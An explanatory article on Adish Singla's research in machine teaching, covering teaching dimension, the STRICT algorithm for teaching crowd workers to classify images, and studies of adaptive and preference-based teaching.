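# Adish Singla's research on machine teaching for human and machine learners

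## What is machine teaching, and how did Singla come to work on it?

Machine teaching is the study of how to choose training data for a learner when the teacher already knows the right answer. The teacher starts with a target model and looks for data, usually as few examples as possible, that will lead a particular learner to it, whereas ordinary machine learning starts with data and looks for a model that fits them. The organizers of *Teaching Machines, Robots, and Humans*, a 2017 workshop at the machine learning conference NIPS, date the subject to the early 1990s, when learning theorists took it up. Adish Singla, a computer scientist who leads the Machine Teaching Group at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS) in Saarbrücken, Germany, has worked on it since 2013.

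*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) starts with an example in which a learner has to find a cut-off between 0 and 1. Numbers below the cut-off are labeled 0, the rest are labeled 1, and all the labels are correct. If the learner sees n random numbers with their labels, neighboring numbers lie about 1/n apart, and the learner knows only that the cut-off is between the largest number labeled 0 and the smallest number labeled 1. Getting the error down to 0.001 therefore takes about 1,000 examples. A learner who can choose which numbers to have labeled needs only about ten, because each label can halve the gap, and ten halvings shrink it about a thousandfold. A teacher who knows the cut-off needs two examples, one just below it and one just above it, no more than 0.001 apart. For an error of one in a million, the learner needs about a million random examples or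 about 20 chosen ones, while the teacher still needs two.

Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, explain the teacher's advantage in terms of bits of information. A learner who asks a yes-or-no question gains at most one bit on average, because the learner does not know which answer is coming. The teacher knows the answer and can pick an example that rules out far more than half of the remaining possibilities.

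Machine teaching is unnecessary when the teacher can simply tell the learner the cut-off, but many learners can take in only examples. Zhu and colleagues describe a geologist who wants students to sort rocks into igneous, sedimentary and metamorphic. The geologist has the boundaries between the classes in mind but cannot transfer them directly to students, and so picks rock samples to show them. Other teachers know what they want but cannot write it down as a model. For example, someone may recognize exactly which pieces of information a program should extract from web pages without knowing what parameters the program needs.

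### How many examples a target takes

A hypothesis is a rule the learner may hold, such as one particular cut-off. The target is the hypothesis the teacher wants the learner to reach. The version space is the set of hypotheses that agree with every example so far. Each new example eliminates the hypotheses that disagree with it, and exact teaching is complete when only the target remains.

Goldman and Kearns (1992) turned this into a measure in *On the Complexity of Teaching*. Each target in a class of hypotheses has a smallest set of labeled examples that leaves only that target in the version space. The teaching dimension of the class is the size of the largest of these sets, so that many examples are enough to teach any target in the class. Liu and Zhu (2015), in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, give an example with the whole numbers from 1 to 10 and eleven possible cut-offs.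 To teach the cut-off 9, the teacher shows 8 as negative and 9 as positive. A cut-off at either end takes one example and every other cut-off takes two, so the teaching dimension is 2.

Goldman and Kearns required the examples to work on every learner that stays consistent with the labels. Without some such condition, the measure would be worthless, because teacher and learner could number the items and hypotheses in advance. The teacher could then teach any hypothesis with one example, showing item five to mean hypothesis five, for instance, whatever the item's label.

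The corresponding measure for learning from random data is the VC dimension, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis introduced in 1971. It is the size of the largest set of points that the hypotheses in a class can label in every possible way. Cut-offs have VC dimension 1 because they can give a single point either label, but no cut-off makes the smaller of two numbers positive and the larger negative. Learning takes more random examples when the VC dimension is higher.

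Goldman and Kearns proved that a class that is easy to learn is not necessarily easy to teach. In one such class, one hypothesis labels every item positive and, for each item, another hypothesis labels only that item negative. The VC dimension is 1, but a teacher whose target is the all-positive hypothesis must show every item, because each example rules out only one other hypothesis. Without the all-positive hypothesis, a single example teaches any of the others. Goldman and Kearns also built a class with the opposite property, where one example teaches any target but the VC dimension equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of hypotheses.

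The second example in the 2018 overview is of this friendlier kind. A support vector machine (SVM) is an algorithm that separates two classes of points with a flat boundary, which is a line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in d dimensions. It chooses the boundary with the widest possible margin to the nearest points. The VC dimension of such boundaries is d + 1, so the amount of random data needed to learn one grows with the number of dimensions. A teacher needs only two points in any number of dimensions, placed on opposite sides of the target boundary so that it cuts the line between them in half at a right angle.

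That comparison somewhat overstates the teacher's advantage, because the d + 1 describes a class of boundaries and the 2 describes one learner. As Liu and Zhu point out, two points are enough for the SVM only because it always picks the boundary with the widest margin. A learner that keeps every consistent hypothesis has no such rule. On a continuous line, no finite number of examples can teach it an exact cut-off, because a gap always remains between the two examples nearest the cut-off, so the teaching dimension is infinite. Two examples can still bring such a learner to within 0.001 of the cut-off.

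### What the teacher must assume about the learner

Zhu and colleagues write the general problem as two optimizations, one inside the other. Let D be the teaching set, meaning the examples that the teacher chooses, and let h be the hypothesis that the learner forms from them. The teacher then has to choose D so as to

minimize TeachingRisk(h) + η × TeachingCost(D), where h = Learner(D).

The learner solves the inner problem, Learner(D), by finding a hypothesis from the data, and the teacher solves the outer one. Teaching risk measures how far the learner ends up from where the teacher wants it, for instance as a distance from the target or as an error rate on a test. Teaching cost is often just the number of examples, though it can also include the mental effort each example requires of a student. The weight η sets how much cost counts relative to risk. A teacher can also fix an acceptable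 risk and minimize the cost, or limit the cost and minimize the risk. The teaching dimension is the special case in which the risk is zero when only the target is left in the version space and infinite otherwise. Zhu had already drawn the threshold comparison and written the objective as a loss plus an effort in *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family*, so the 2018 overview did more to organize the field than to found it.

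Finding the best D is hard even for simple learners. With a version-space learner, each example "covers" the hypotheses it rules out, and the teacher wants the fewest examples that cover everything except the target. This is the set cover problem, for which nobody knows an algorithm that is both exact and fast in general. A teacher can instead use a greedy rule and always show the example that rules out the most remaining hypotheses. Singla (2019) states in *Machine Teaching*, a lecture for students, that the greedy set is larger than the best one by at most a factor of the logarithm of the number of hypotheses.

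The biggest assumption is in "h = Learner(D)". To solve the outer problem, the teacher needs a learner model, which predicts what the learner will do with any data it might receive. Zhu and colleagues show what happens when this model is wrong, using a straight line through the origin, y = wx, where the slope w is the target. For ordinary least squares, the textbook method of fitting a line, one example on the line is enough because a single point fixes the slope. Ridge regression adds a penalty of strength λ on large slopes, so the learner's slope is closer to zero than the data suggest. The teacher has to compensate by showing a point off the line, at y = wx + λw/x, so that the shrinkage brings the learner back to w.

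Now suppose the target slope is 1 and the teacher believes that λ = 1. The teacher shows the point x = 1, y = 2. A ridge learner computes the slope as xy/(x² + λ), which for λ = 1 gives 2/2 = 1. If the learner's λ is really 2, the same point gives a slope of 2/3, and a least-squares learner would get 2. Both learners apply their own rules correctly, but the teacher chose the point for a learner with λ = 1. If the learner with λ = 2 were given the teacher's λ, it could convert the point to x = 1, y = 3 and recover the right slope, but most learning algorithms do not account for being taught. The teacher's point is also, strictly speaking, a false example, because the target line does not pass through it. Zhu and colleagues remark that letting teachers attach any label to an example may raise ethical questions in education.

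A teacher with a faulty model of the learner can still keep some of its advantage over a learner working alone. Mirenzi and Admoni simulated a learner that infers a reward function, a numerical score for outcomes, from pairs of options with the better one marked. When the learner chose its own questions, it needed about 1.6 rounds per feature of the task to reach a set level of accuracy. With teachers who knew its state perfectly, it needed about 0.8. When four teachers took turns without seeing what the others had taught, it needed about 1.1, because some of their lessons repeated what it already knew. These teachers had an outdated view of the learner's progress, which is a milder fault than the ridge teacher's wrong idea of how the learner learns.

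### Kinds of teaching problem

The mathematics is the same whether the teacher and learner are people or computers, but the practical difficulties differ. When a computer teaches a person, as in a tutoring system, it has to model the learner with a psychological theory, which can only be approximate. When a person teaches a computer, the learner's algorithm may be known exactly, and the main weakness is the teacher. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an expert who selects or even writes informative documents could train a text classifier much faster than one who labels the documents the computer selects.

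The order of examples also matters when the learner is a person or an algorithm that updates after every example, so the teacher must plan a sequence. For a learner that processes all its data at once, the teacher only needs to choose a set. Teaching in sequence also lets the teacher observe the learner and adjust, and Singla later studied how much this helps.

Teachers perhaps differ most in how much they know about the learner. Some know the learner's algorithm and its settings, so they can tackle the two-level problem directly. Others can only supply data and observe how well the learner does. A teacher between these extremes might know that the learner runs ridge regression but not know λ. No finite teaching set will then teach the slope exactly, according to Zhu and colleagues, but the teacher can ask the learner for a prediction on a new x and use the reply to narrow down λ. A similar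 difficulty arises in a classroom, where learners with different settings all receive the same examples. In general no set is perfect for everyone, so the teacher has to decide whether to plan for the worst-off learner or for the average.

In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the training data of a machine learning system. This has the same mathematical form as machine teaching, with the attacker as the teacher and a harmful model as the target. Singla has published on both helpful teaching and poisoning, and the group's publication list at MPI-SWS also includes work on defenses.

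### From crowdsourcing to machine teaching

Singla came to the subject through crowdsourcing, in which many people online each do small tasks. After several years as a developer on the Bing search engine, Singla took a doctorate at ETH Zurich under Andreas Krause, studying how systems that depend on crowds can learn about their participants and motivate them. A Facebook Research profile from that time already lists "Teaching and training the crowd" among the topics. A first workshop paper on it came out in 2013, and a full paper on teaching crowd workers to classify images came out in 2014. The thesis, *Learning and Incentives in Crowd-Powered Systems*, followed in 2017, and Singla joined MPI-SWS that October. The same year Singla organized the NIPS workshop with Maya Cakmak, Xiaojin Zhu, Sandra Zilles and Anna Rafferty. Singla and Zhu (2017) gave a tutorial there that covered much of *An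 Overview of Machine Teaching*, which Singla wrote with Zhu, Zilles and Rafferty. In 2022 the European Research Council awarded Singla 1.5 million euros over five years for work on automated teaching of open-ended skills such as programming, according to MPI-SWS's *News 2022* (2022). In 2026 the group's home page at MPI-SWS lists its interests as machine teaching, educational technology, learning sciences, human creativity and human computation, and most of its recent news concerns generative AI in education and creative work.

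Singla has acknowledged a wide gap between the theory and human learners. In *Machine Teaching*, a talk in Wisconsin, Singla (2018) described most existing algorithmic results as confined to "simple, idealistic settings" and not rich enough for two intended applications, teaching volunteers who identify species for biodiversity projects and training medical students on surgical simulators. In the 2019 lecture, Singla retold the threshold example with pictures of insects, which the learner must sort into weevils and wasps by their contrast. Two pictures suffice in theory, but on the slide Singla calls this "more suitable for poisoning attacks, less for educational settings". People draw inferences imperfectly and forget what they have seen. They may also get bored, or look at a different feature from the one the teacher had in mind. In the 2018 talk, Singla proposed to start by modeling two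 of the ways real learners differ from the ideal, their limited computing capacity and their preference for some hypotheses over others.

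## How can a computer teach crowd workers to classify images?

Workers on crowdsourcing sites such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk label large numbers of images for small payments, and many of the labels are wrong. Researchers had mostly dealt with this by combining several workers' labels, or by including questions with known answers to identify careless workers. In *Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify*, Singla, Bogunovic and colleagues (2014) tried to make the workers more accurate by teaching them first.

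Workers are needed because most of the images have no labels yet, so Singla and colleagues assume that experts have labeled only a small pool of examples, such as 160 pictures of butterflies and moths. The computer picks a few images from the pool and shows them one at a time. The worker guesses each label and then sees the correct one. The worker then labels new images alone, and the hope is that anyone who can sort the pool can also sort the rest. The computer is a non-adaptive teacher, meaning that it fixes the sequence in advance and does not adjust it to the worker's guesses.

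### A worker who jumps between hypotheses

The classical learner of Goldman and Kearns permanently discards a hypothesis at the first contradiction, but people are less strict. In the 2014 model, a worker starts with a hypothesis drawn at random from a prior distribution P₀, which gives each hypothesis h a starting weight P₀(h). The worker keeps that hypothesis until an example contradicts it, then draws again at random, with higher probability for hypotheses that past examples contradicted less.

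Each hypothesis h gives an image x a score h(x). The sign of the score is the label, and its size |h(x)| is the confidence. If the hypothesis is a straight boundary between two classes, confidence grows with the image's distance from the boundary. After t examples, the chance of jumping to h is

P_t(h) = P₀(h) × W_t(h) / Z_t,

where W_t(h) is the product of 1/(1 + exp(α|h(x)|)) over all the examples so far that h gets wrong, and Z_t makes the probabilities add up to one. A confident mistake therefore costs a hypothesis more weight than a borderline one.

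The number α sets how heavily contradictions count. With a confidence of 1, one contradiction cuts a hypothesis to 27% of its weight when α = 1 and to 12% when α = 2. As α goes to infinity, the remaining weight goes to zero, which gives the classical learner, who never errs in discarding a hypothesis. Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo (2026), in *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors*, note that most models of machine teaching still assume a learner who makes no errors of deduction, although people and language models both make them when working from a few examples.

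### How STRICT picks the images

The teacher has to find the smallest teaching set A that brings the worker's expected error on the pool down to a tolerance ε. The error of a hypothesis h, written err(h), is the share of pool images on which h disagrees with the target h\*. The worker's expected error after seeing A is the average of err(h) over all hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities P(h|A).

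This problem is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as set cover and many similar problems. Singla and colleagues prove this using the case where α is infinite. In that case, if the tolerance is small enough, the teacher must contradict every wrong hypothesis with as few images as possible, which is the set cover problem.

A greedy teacher, who always adds the image that helps most at the moment, is fast but can do badly in general. It does well when the quantity it maximizes is submodular, which is a precise form of diminishing returns. A function F of sets is submodular if adding x to a small set A raises F by at least as much as adding x to any larger set B that contains A:

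F(A ∪ {x}) − F(A) ≥ F(B ∪ {x}) − F(B).

The reduction in expected error does not have this property, as an example with four images shows. A worker may hold the target or one of two wrong hypotheses, all equally likely at the start. Hypothesis h₁ is wrong on images x₁ and x₂, so its error is 0.5, and h₂ is wrong only on x₃, so its error is 0.25. Every confidence is 1 and α is 2. The initial expected error is (0 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3 = 0.25. If the teacher shows x₃ first, h₂ loses weight to the target and h₁ in equal parts, and the expected error stays at exactly 0.25. If the teacher shows x₁ first, showing x₃ next cuts the remaining error in half. Because x₃ reduces the error more after x₁ than it does at the start, a greedy teacher who looked only at expected error could underrate it.

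Singla and colleagues avoid this by leaving out the rescaling. Let Q(h|A) be the weight of h after the examples in A, before division by Z. Their surrogate objective is

F(A) = Σ (P₀(h) − Q(h|A)) × err(h),

summed over all hypotheses. It measures how much weight the wrong hypotheses have lost, and a hypothesis that makes more mistakes counts for more. F is submodular, because each further contradiction takes a fixed share of whatever weight is left. Their algorithm, STRICT (Submodular Teaching for cRowdsourcIng ClassificaTion), starts with an empty set and keeps adding the image that raises F most. It stops when F(A) reaches the starting error minus P₀(h\*) × ε, which is enough to ensure an expected error of at most ε.

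In the four-image example, x₁ and x₂ would each raise F by 0.147, x₃ would raise it by 0.073, and x₄, which no hypothesis gets wrong, would add nothing. If STRICT breaks the tie by picking x₁, the gain from x₂ drops to 0.017 because h₁ has already lost most of its weight, while x₃ would still add 0.073. STRICT therefore picks x₃ second and x₂ third.

| Images shown | Probability of target | Probability of h₁ | Probability of h₂ | Expected error |
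|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.25 |
| x₁ | 0.472 | 0.056 | 0.472 | 0.146 |
| x₁, x₃ | 0.807 | 0.096 | 0.096 | 0.072 |
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 0.882 | 0.013 | 0.105 | 0.033 |

With a tolerance of 5%, STRICT stops after the third image. A teacher that assumes α is infinite stops after two, because x₁ and x₃ together contradict both wrong hypotheses. If the worker's α is actually 2, the expected error at that point is 0.072, although the teacher calculates it as zero.

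The probabilities in the table come from the formula for P_t. They differ slightly from the probabilities that a worker who follows the jumping rule will hold each hypothesis, although Singla and colleagues state in a lemma that the two are equal. After x₁, only the workers who started with h₁, a third of the total, jump, so the expected error under the jumping rule is 0.132, while the formula gives 0.146. The formula would be exact if a contradicted worker kept the old hypothesis with probability 1/(1 + exp(α|h(x)|)). STRICT and its guarantees use the formula.

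### What the two theorems guarantee

Write OPT(ε) for the smallest number of examples that brings the expected error down to ε. According to Theorem 1, STRICT reaches error ε after at most

OPT(P₀(h\*) × ε/2) × log(1/(P₀(h\*) × ε))

examples, where the logarithm is natural. The proof uses a 1978 result of George Nemhauser and colleagues on greedy maximization. If the best set of k examples achieves some value of F, then k greedy steps achieve at least 63% of it, and further steps close the gap exponentially fast.

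The guarantee is weaker than the phrase "near-optimal" suggests, because it compares STRICT with the smallest teaching set that meets a much stricter goal. Suppose there are 100 equally likely hypotheses and the tolerance is 10%. To get within that tolerance, STRICT needs at most about seven times as many examples as the smallest set that reaches 0.05% error. The bound gets looser as P₀(h\*), the probability that a worker thinks of the target unprompted, gets smaller. The guarantee can also be empty, because there may be no set that meets the stricter goal. In the four-image example, STRICT gets below 10% error with two images, but the theorem compares it with a set that reaches 1.7%, and all four images together only reach 3.3%.

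Theorem 1 says nothing about how large OPT is. Theorem 2 fills this in for hypotheses that are flat boundaries, and states that STRICT gets the error below ε after at most

m = 8 log²(2/ε)

examples. Solving for the error gives ε = 2 exp(−√(m/8)). Singla and colleagues describe this as an exponential reduction in error, but the error falls exponentially in the square root of the number of examples, which is slower. The bound is 72 examples for an error of 10% and 225 for an error of 1%.

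The theorem also requires a rich pool of images. The boundaries of all the hypotheses divide the space of images into regions, and each hypothesis gives all the images within a region the same label. Each region must contain at least m images, so that the teacher can repeat a lesson with new images. For a 10% error, that means 72 images per region. Even two different lines make at least three regions, which would require 216 images, more than any pool in the experiments held.

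To prove Theorem 2, Singla and colleagues analyze a different teacher that chooses images partly at random. This teacher looks for a region where the hypotheses, counted by weight, are evenly split over the label. If there is none, it finds two neighboring regions with opposite majorities and shows an image from one of them at random. Each image cuts the odds against the target by at least an eighth on average. Some fixed sequence must do as well as the random one, which gives a bound on OPT, and Theorem 1 is then used to derive a bound for STRICT. When all hypotheses are equally likely, the number of images the random teacher needs grows with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. The short formula in Theorem 2 omits this dependence, so it is best read as holding for a fixed prior weight on the target.

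### Tests on Mechanical Turk

STRICT needs a feature description of each pool image and a list of hypotheses that workers might hold. Singla and colleagues obtained these differently in each of three tasks.

In the first task, workers had to tell apart two made-up insect species, Vespula and Weevil. The researchers drew the insects by computer and varied the size and color of the head and body, so they knew each insect's features. Vespula tended to have large heads that contrasted with their bodies. The hypotheses were boundaries in eight directions, which covered workers who ignored one of these two features or read it backwards.

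The second task was to tell butterflies from moths in photographs, where nobody could say in advance which features mattered. The researchers asked 60 workers to label all 160 pool images. They ran software based on a model by Peter Welinder and colleagues, which uses only the labels to infer each image's position on a two-dimensional map and the line each worker uses to separate butterflies from moths. Some workers, for example, tended to mistake certain moths for butterflies. The researchers kept 15 of the 60 lines as hypotheses and added the line that best separated the two classes as the target.

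The third task was to recognize the endangered red-cockaded woodpecker among three species. The researchers used a dataset in which Mechanical Turk workers had already marked 312 attributes of each bird. They kept the 13 that varied most between woodpecker species and assumed that a worker would rely on at most two. Including the target, this made 339 hypotheses. The target used three attributes, a solid breast, a solid belly and a red crown, each of which made a bird less likely to be red-cockaded. In all three tasks, the researchers removed any pool images that the target misclassified.

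The groups of workers differed in teaching method and in number of teaching images, which ranged from zero to seven, or to nine for butterflies. The workers then labeled 10 to 16 new images without feedback. One comparison group learned from random images, and another from images chosen by SetCover, the greedy teacher that assumes infinite α.

| Task | Workers | STRICT against no teaching | STRICT against random images | STRICT against SetCover |
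|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic insects | 780 | p < 0.001 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.05 |
| Butterflies and moths | 300 | p = 0.01 | no test reported | no test reported |
| Woodpeckers | 520 | p < 0.001 | p = 0.07 | p = 0.002 |

Here p is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the methods were equally good. The evidence that teaching helps is strong in all three tasks, but this is also easier to show, since the untaught workers had seen no labeled examples. The evidence that STRICT's choice of images beats a random choice is weaker. STRICT had the lower average error in every task, but the woodpecker result misses the usual threshold of 0.05 and the insect result only just meets it. The comparisons between STRICT and the other teachers used group averages, paired by number of teaching images, so each test had only about four pairs.

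The methods also ordered the images differently. SetCover started with hard images near the boundary, which are efficient for a learner who never makes mistakes. STRICT started with easy images and moved on to harder ones, although nobody had programmed it to. In the learner model, a wrong hypothesis loses more weight when it misclassifies an image confidently, so clear cases are more useful at the start.

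In *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations* (2018), Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues tested a version of STRICT for more than two classes. The experiment again used Mechanical Turk, with about 40 people per group and 20 teaching images. On scans of diseased and healthy retinas, people taught by STRICT got 64.6% of the test images right, against 51.1% for people who saw random images. The figures were 51.9% and 47.1% on handwritten Chinese characters, and 65.0% and 65.2% on five species of butterfly, where STRICT gave no gain. The researchers also noticed that STRICT tends to pick outliers, images that separate the hypotheses well but look unlike the rest of their class.

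### What if the teacher is wrong about the worker?

STRICT depends on the teacher having the right hypotheses, starting weights and rule for how workers change their minds. Nobody can observe these directly in a person. The labels from 60 workers show how people sorted butterflies before any teaching, but not how they respond to being corrected. The woodpecker hypotheses were largely guesswork. A worker who classified images by the tree in the background would be using a hypothesis not on the list, and STRICT would not choose images to correct it.

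A result from Mac Aodha and colleagues suggests that the list of hypotheses matters. Their method, EXPLAIN, builds on STRICT, highlights the informative parts of each image and favors typical images. With hypotheses derived from a neural network, people taught by EXPLAIN classified only 46.4% of the Chinese characters correctly, less than people who saw random images with the same kind of highlighting. The researchers then rebuilt the hypotheses from 51 workers' judgments of which characters looked alike, and accuracy rose to 65.4%. They had also rescored by hand how easy the highlighting was to interpret, so the new hypotheses may not account for the whole gain. With STRICT, which does not use those scores, accuracy rose only from 51.9% to 53.1%.

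Singla and colleagues used simulations to test what happens when the teacher assumes the wrong α. Any value between 1 and 5 worked about as well as the simulated worker's true one, and all of these did much better than infinite α. This suggests that the teacher doesn't need to know α exactly, but the simulated workers still drew on the teacher's list of hypotheses and otherwise changed their minds exactly as the teacher assumed.

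*Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge* (Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues, 2020), a later paper from Singla's group, examines more generally how the learner's final error and the size of the teaching set change when the teacher has one thing wrong. It uses a simpler version of the model, in which each contradiction multiplies a hypothesis's weight by 1 − η. The learning rate η corresponds to α, and η = 1 gives the classical learner.

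Mistakes about the starting weights do little harm. If the teacher's weights are too low by at most a fraction δ₁ and too high by at most a fraction δ₂, the learner's error is at most ε(1 + δ₂)/(1 − δ₁), where ε is the intended error. When every weight is within 20% of the truth, the error is at most 1.5 times the intended one. The teaching set is also no larger than a teacher who knew the correct weights would need to reach an error a third lower than intended.

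Devidze and colleagues show that if the teacher overestimates the learner's learning rate, however slightly, there are tasks on which the learner ends up wrong at least half the time. If the teacher underestimates the rate, again however slightly, there are tasks on which it shows more examples than a well-informed teacher would need to bring the error as close to zero as one likes. Both problems appeared when they simulated learners on the butterfly and moth images.

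This can be reconciled with the finding that a wrong α hardly matters, because Devidze and colleagues found that most of the damage came from the teacher misjudging when to stop, and less from its choice of images. In the four-image example, too, the teacher that assumes infinite α picks the right first two images but stops too early. The researchers set the number of images themselves in the Mechanical Turk experiments, so the teacher could not make this mistake there.

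Devidze and colleagues also studied teachers who have labels for only part of the pool, or whose features differ somewhat from the ones the learner sees. These teachers can still succeed if the task is smooth, meaning that small shifts in an image's features rarely change its label under any hypothesis. With few labels, the pool must also contain close substitutes for the most useful images. In one constructed case, two extreme images are enough to teach the target, but a teacher who lacks them needs six. The butterfly and moth images met these conditions well enough for teaching to work with labels for only half of them. However, all the learners were simulated and followed the kind of updating rule the teacher expected, and the analysis does not cover people who learn in some other way.

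As a practical remedy, Devidze and colleagues propose checking the learner's actual progress to decide when to stop. An adaptive teacher of this general kind came before STRICT. In the 2013 workshop paper *On Actively Teaching the Crowd to Classify*, Singla, Bogunovic and colleagues used each guess to update the teacher's estimate of what the worker believed. Their model had a second parameter, eagerness, for how far a worker would jump from one hypothesis to another. In simulations, using the guesses as feedback improved the teaching when workers answered reliably and made it worse when they answered erratically. For the tests on Mechanical Turk, with 210 workers on insects and 420 on butterflies, the researchers switched off both eagerness and feedback. Their teacher did better than randomly chosen images in both tasks, though on butterflies the random images caught up as the lessons got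 longer. The 2014 paper dropped feedback altogether, on the grounds that a fixed sequence is easier to deploy.

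## How much does a teacher gain from watching the learner?

STRICT fixes its lesson in advance, and Singla's earlier trials of feedback gave mixed results in simulation. Neither project showed how much feedback could help at best. In *Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching*, Chen, Singla and colleagues (2018) studied this question using a simpler learner, who makes no errors and always holds a hypothesis from the version space. They compared an adaptive teacher, who sees the learner's current hypothesis before choosing each example, with a non-adaptive teacher, who knows only the starting hypothesis. The adaptive teacher had no advantage for the learner models that theorists had studied most.

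### When watching can help

A version space usually contains many hypotheses, so a learner model has to specify which one the learner adopts. Chen and colleagues use a preference function σ(h′; h), which gives each candidate h′ a number that may depend on the current hypothesis h. After each example, the learner moves to the hypothesis in the version space with the lowest number. If several tie, the learner may pick any of them, so the teacher has to plan for the worst pick. Chen and colleagues measure the difficulty of teaching by the number of examples needed in that worst case.

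In the classical model of Goldman and Kearns, σ is constant, so the learner may hold any consistent hypothesis. In another well-known model, σ depends only on h′, so all hypotheses have one fixed ranking. In both models, the learner's current hypothesis doesn't affect its next one. The teacher already knows every label, so it can work out the version space without watching the learner. It has to eliminate every other hypothesis that ranks at least as high as the target, and the smallest set of examples that does this is the same whether or not the teacher watches.

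Watching the learner can help only if the learner's preferences depend on its current hypothesis, so that the teacher can steer it through intermediate hypotheses. The learner must also rank some hypotheses equally, because otherwise the teacher can predict every move from the starting hypothesis. A learner that prefers small changes often meets both conditions.

### Teaching one rectangle to a learner who believes in two

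In Chen and colleagues' main example, a hypothesis is one rectangle or two separate rectangles on a grid. Cells inside a rectangle are positive and all others are negative. The learner prefers to keep the same number of rectangles and to move as few edges as possible. It goes from two rectangles to one only in special cases, such as when one has shrunk to a single cell that turns out to be negative.

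Suppose the target is one rectangle, and the learner starts with that rectangle plus a second one, a strip 15 cells long. An adaptive teacher shows the middle cell of the strip as a negative example. The learner can exclude it by moving either the left or the right edge, and the two options are equally preferred because each moves one edge. Either way, at most seven cells remain. The teacher sees which cells remain and shows the middle one again. Repeating this step leaves at most three cells, then one, then none, so four examples are enough.

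A non-adaptive teacher does not know which half of the strip the learner kept after the first example. If it skips any cell, the learner may have narrowed the strip to that cell, so it has to show all 15. For a strip of 1,023 cells, the adaptive teacher needs 10 examples and the non-adaptive teacher needs 1,023. Chen and colleagues state the general result as the ratio of the number of examples the non-adaptive teacher needs to the number the adaptive teacher needs. This ratio is at least of order |h₀|/log|h₀|, where |h₀| is the number of positive cells in the starting hypothesis.

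The gain is smaller in the other example, where the hypotheses are the points of a square lattice with n points on each side. Each example rules out only one point. If that is the learner's current point, the learner moves to the nearest remaining one. It breaks ties in favor of larger coordinates, which often still leaves a choice between moving right and moving up. Suppose the learner starts at (2, 2) and the target is (7, 7). The path takes ten steps, each requiring one example. An adaptive teacher may also have to block five points that would lead the learner past the target, so it needs at most 15 examples. A non-adaptive teacher has to force one predictable path by blocking the alternatives along the way, and needs at least 20. The difference grows in proportion to n, but on these counts adapting saves only a quarter of the examples.

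Finding the best adaptive teacher exactly is usually impractical because the calculation covers every combination of hypothesis and version space. Chen and colleagues propose a greedy rule that picks the example leaving the fewest hypotheses the learner ranks at least as high as the target. The rule comes within a logarithmic factor of the best adaptive teacher if no intermediate hypothesis offers a shortcut to the target and the teacher has a rich enough choice of examples. When these conditions fail, Chen and colleagues suggest splitting the lesson into stages. For the learner with two rectangles, the teacher first gets the learner to drop the extra rectangle and then to adjust the other.

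In simulations on a 15 × 15 grid, the adaptive teacher had a large advantage only when the learner started with two rectangles and the target had one. The researchers also simulated learners who sometimes ignored their preferences and jumped to a random hypothesis consistent with the examples. Even when learners did this 90% of the time, the adaptive teacher needed far fewer examples than a greedy set-cover teacher. Random jumps are a fairly mild departure from the learner model because they do not consistently pull the learner in a direction the teacher does not expect.

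### Do people make small changes?

Chen and colleagues then tested on Mechanical Turk whether people behave like the model. In the first study, 215 people did ten trials each on a 12 × 12 grid. They saw some green and blue cells and drew one or two rectangles that contained all the green cells and none of the blue ones. The researchers then changed the colored cells and asked the participants to update their drawing.

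In some trials, people could use either one or two rectangles both before and after the change. They kept the same number in 81% of these trials when the target had one rectangle, and in 68% when it had two. When people had to start with two rectangles and could then switch to one, they kept two in 89% of trials. Those who stayed with one rectangle tended to leave it unchanged if it still fitted, or to move it only a little.

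The model's learner never adds a second rectangle while one still fits. But when the target had two rectangles, about half of the people who had drawn one added another even though one still fit. Chen and colleagues warn that the drawing tool may have favored small edits, because people could drag the edges of their earlier rectangles. They suggest a follow-up in which people draw from scratch each time.

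In the second study, 200 people did five trials each on an 8 × 8 grid. A teacher revealed one cell at a time, and the person updated the rectangles after each one. The researchers randomly assigned each trial to the adaptive teacher, the set-cover teacher or a teacher that chose cells at random, and counted how many examples the person needed to reach the target. They stopped a trial once the teacher had revealed 60% of the cells. The adaptive teacher needed significantly fewer examples than the others, and the random teacher needed the most. The set-cover teacher did nearly as well as the adaptive one when the target had two rectangles, because it takes at most 12 examples to determine where both are. Most of the adaptive teacher's advantage came when people started with two rectangles and had to learn one.

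This result does not isolate the value of watching. The adaptive teacher watched the learner and also accounted for learners' preference for small changes, while the set-cover teacher did neither. A cleaner comparison would have used a non-adaptive teacher that accounted for the same preference. The researchers left that teacher out because its fixed sequence, designed for an ideal learner, might never bring a real person to the target. That risk is a practical reason to watch learners, and it does not depend on the theorems about ties.

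### Choosing the learner's preferences

Chen and colleagues took the learner's preferences as given, but theorists often ask which preferences would make teaching easiest. *Preference-Based Batch and Sequential Teaching* (Mansouri, Chen and colleagues, 2020), a longer version of a 2019 conference paper from Singla's group, puts several such models into one framework. Its preference function σ(h′; H, h) can depend on the version space H as well as on the current hypothesis h. Each model restricts what σ may depend on. A model's teaching dimension is the number of examples needed to teach the hardest target under the best preference function the model allows.

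Even a fixed ranking of hypotheses can greatly reduce the number of examples a teacher needs. In the mirror image of Goldman and Kearns's hard-to-teach class, with 100 items, one hypothesis labels every item negative, and each of the others labels a single item positive. Teaching the all-negative hypothesis takes 100 examples in the worst-case model. If the learner prefers that hypothesis by default, teaching it takes no examples, and teaching any of the others takes one, its positive item.

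This is preference-based teaching. In recursive teaching, the teacher finds the hypotheses that are easiest to teach, removes them from the class, and repeats this with those that are left. Each hypothesis then only has to be distinguished from those still in the class when it is taught. In the example, the teacher removes the 100 single-item hypotheses first and the all-negative one last. For finite classes, the recursive and preference-based teaching dimensions are equal.

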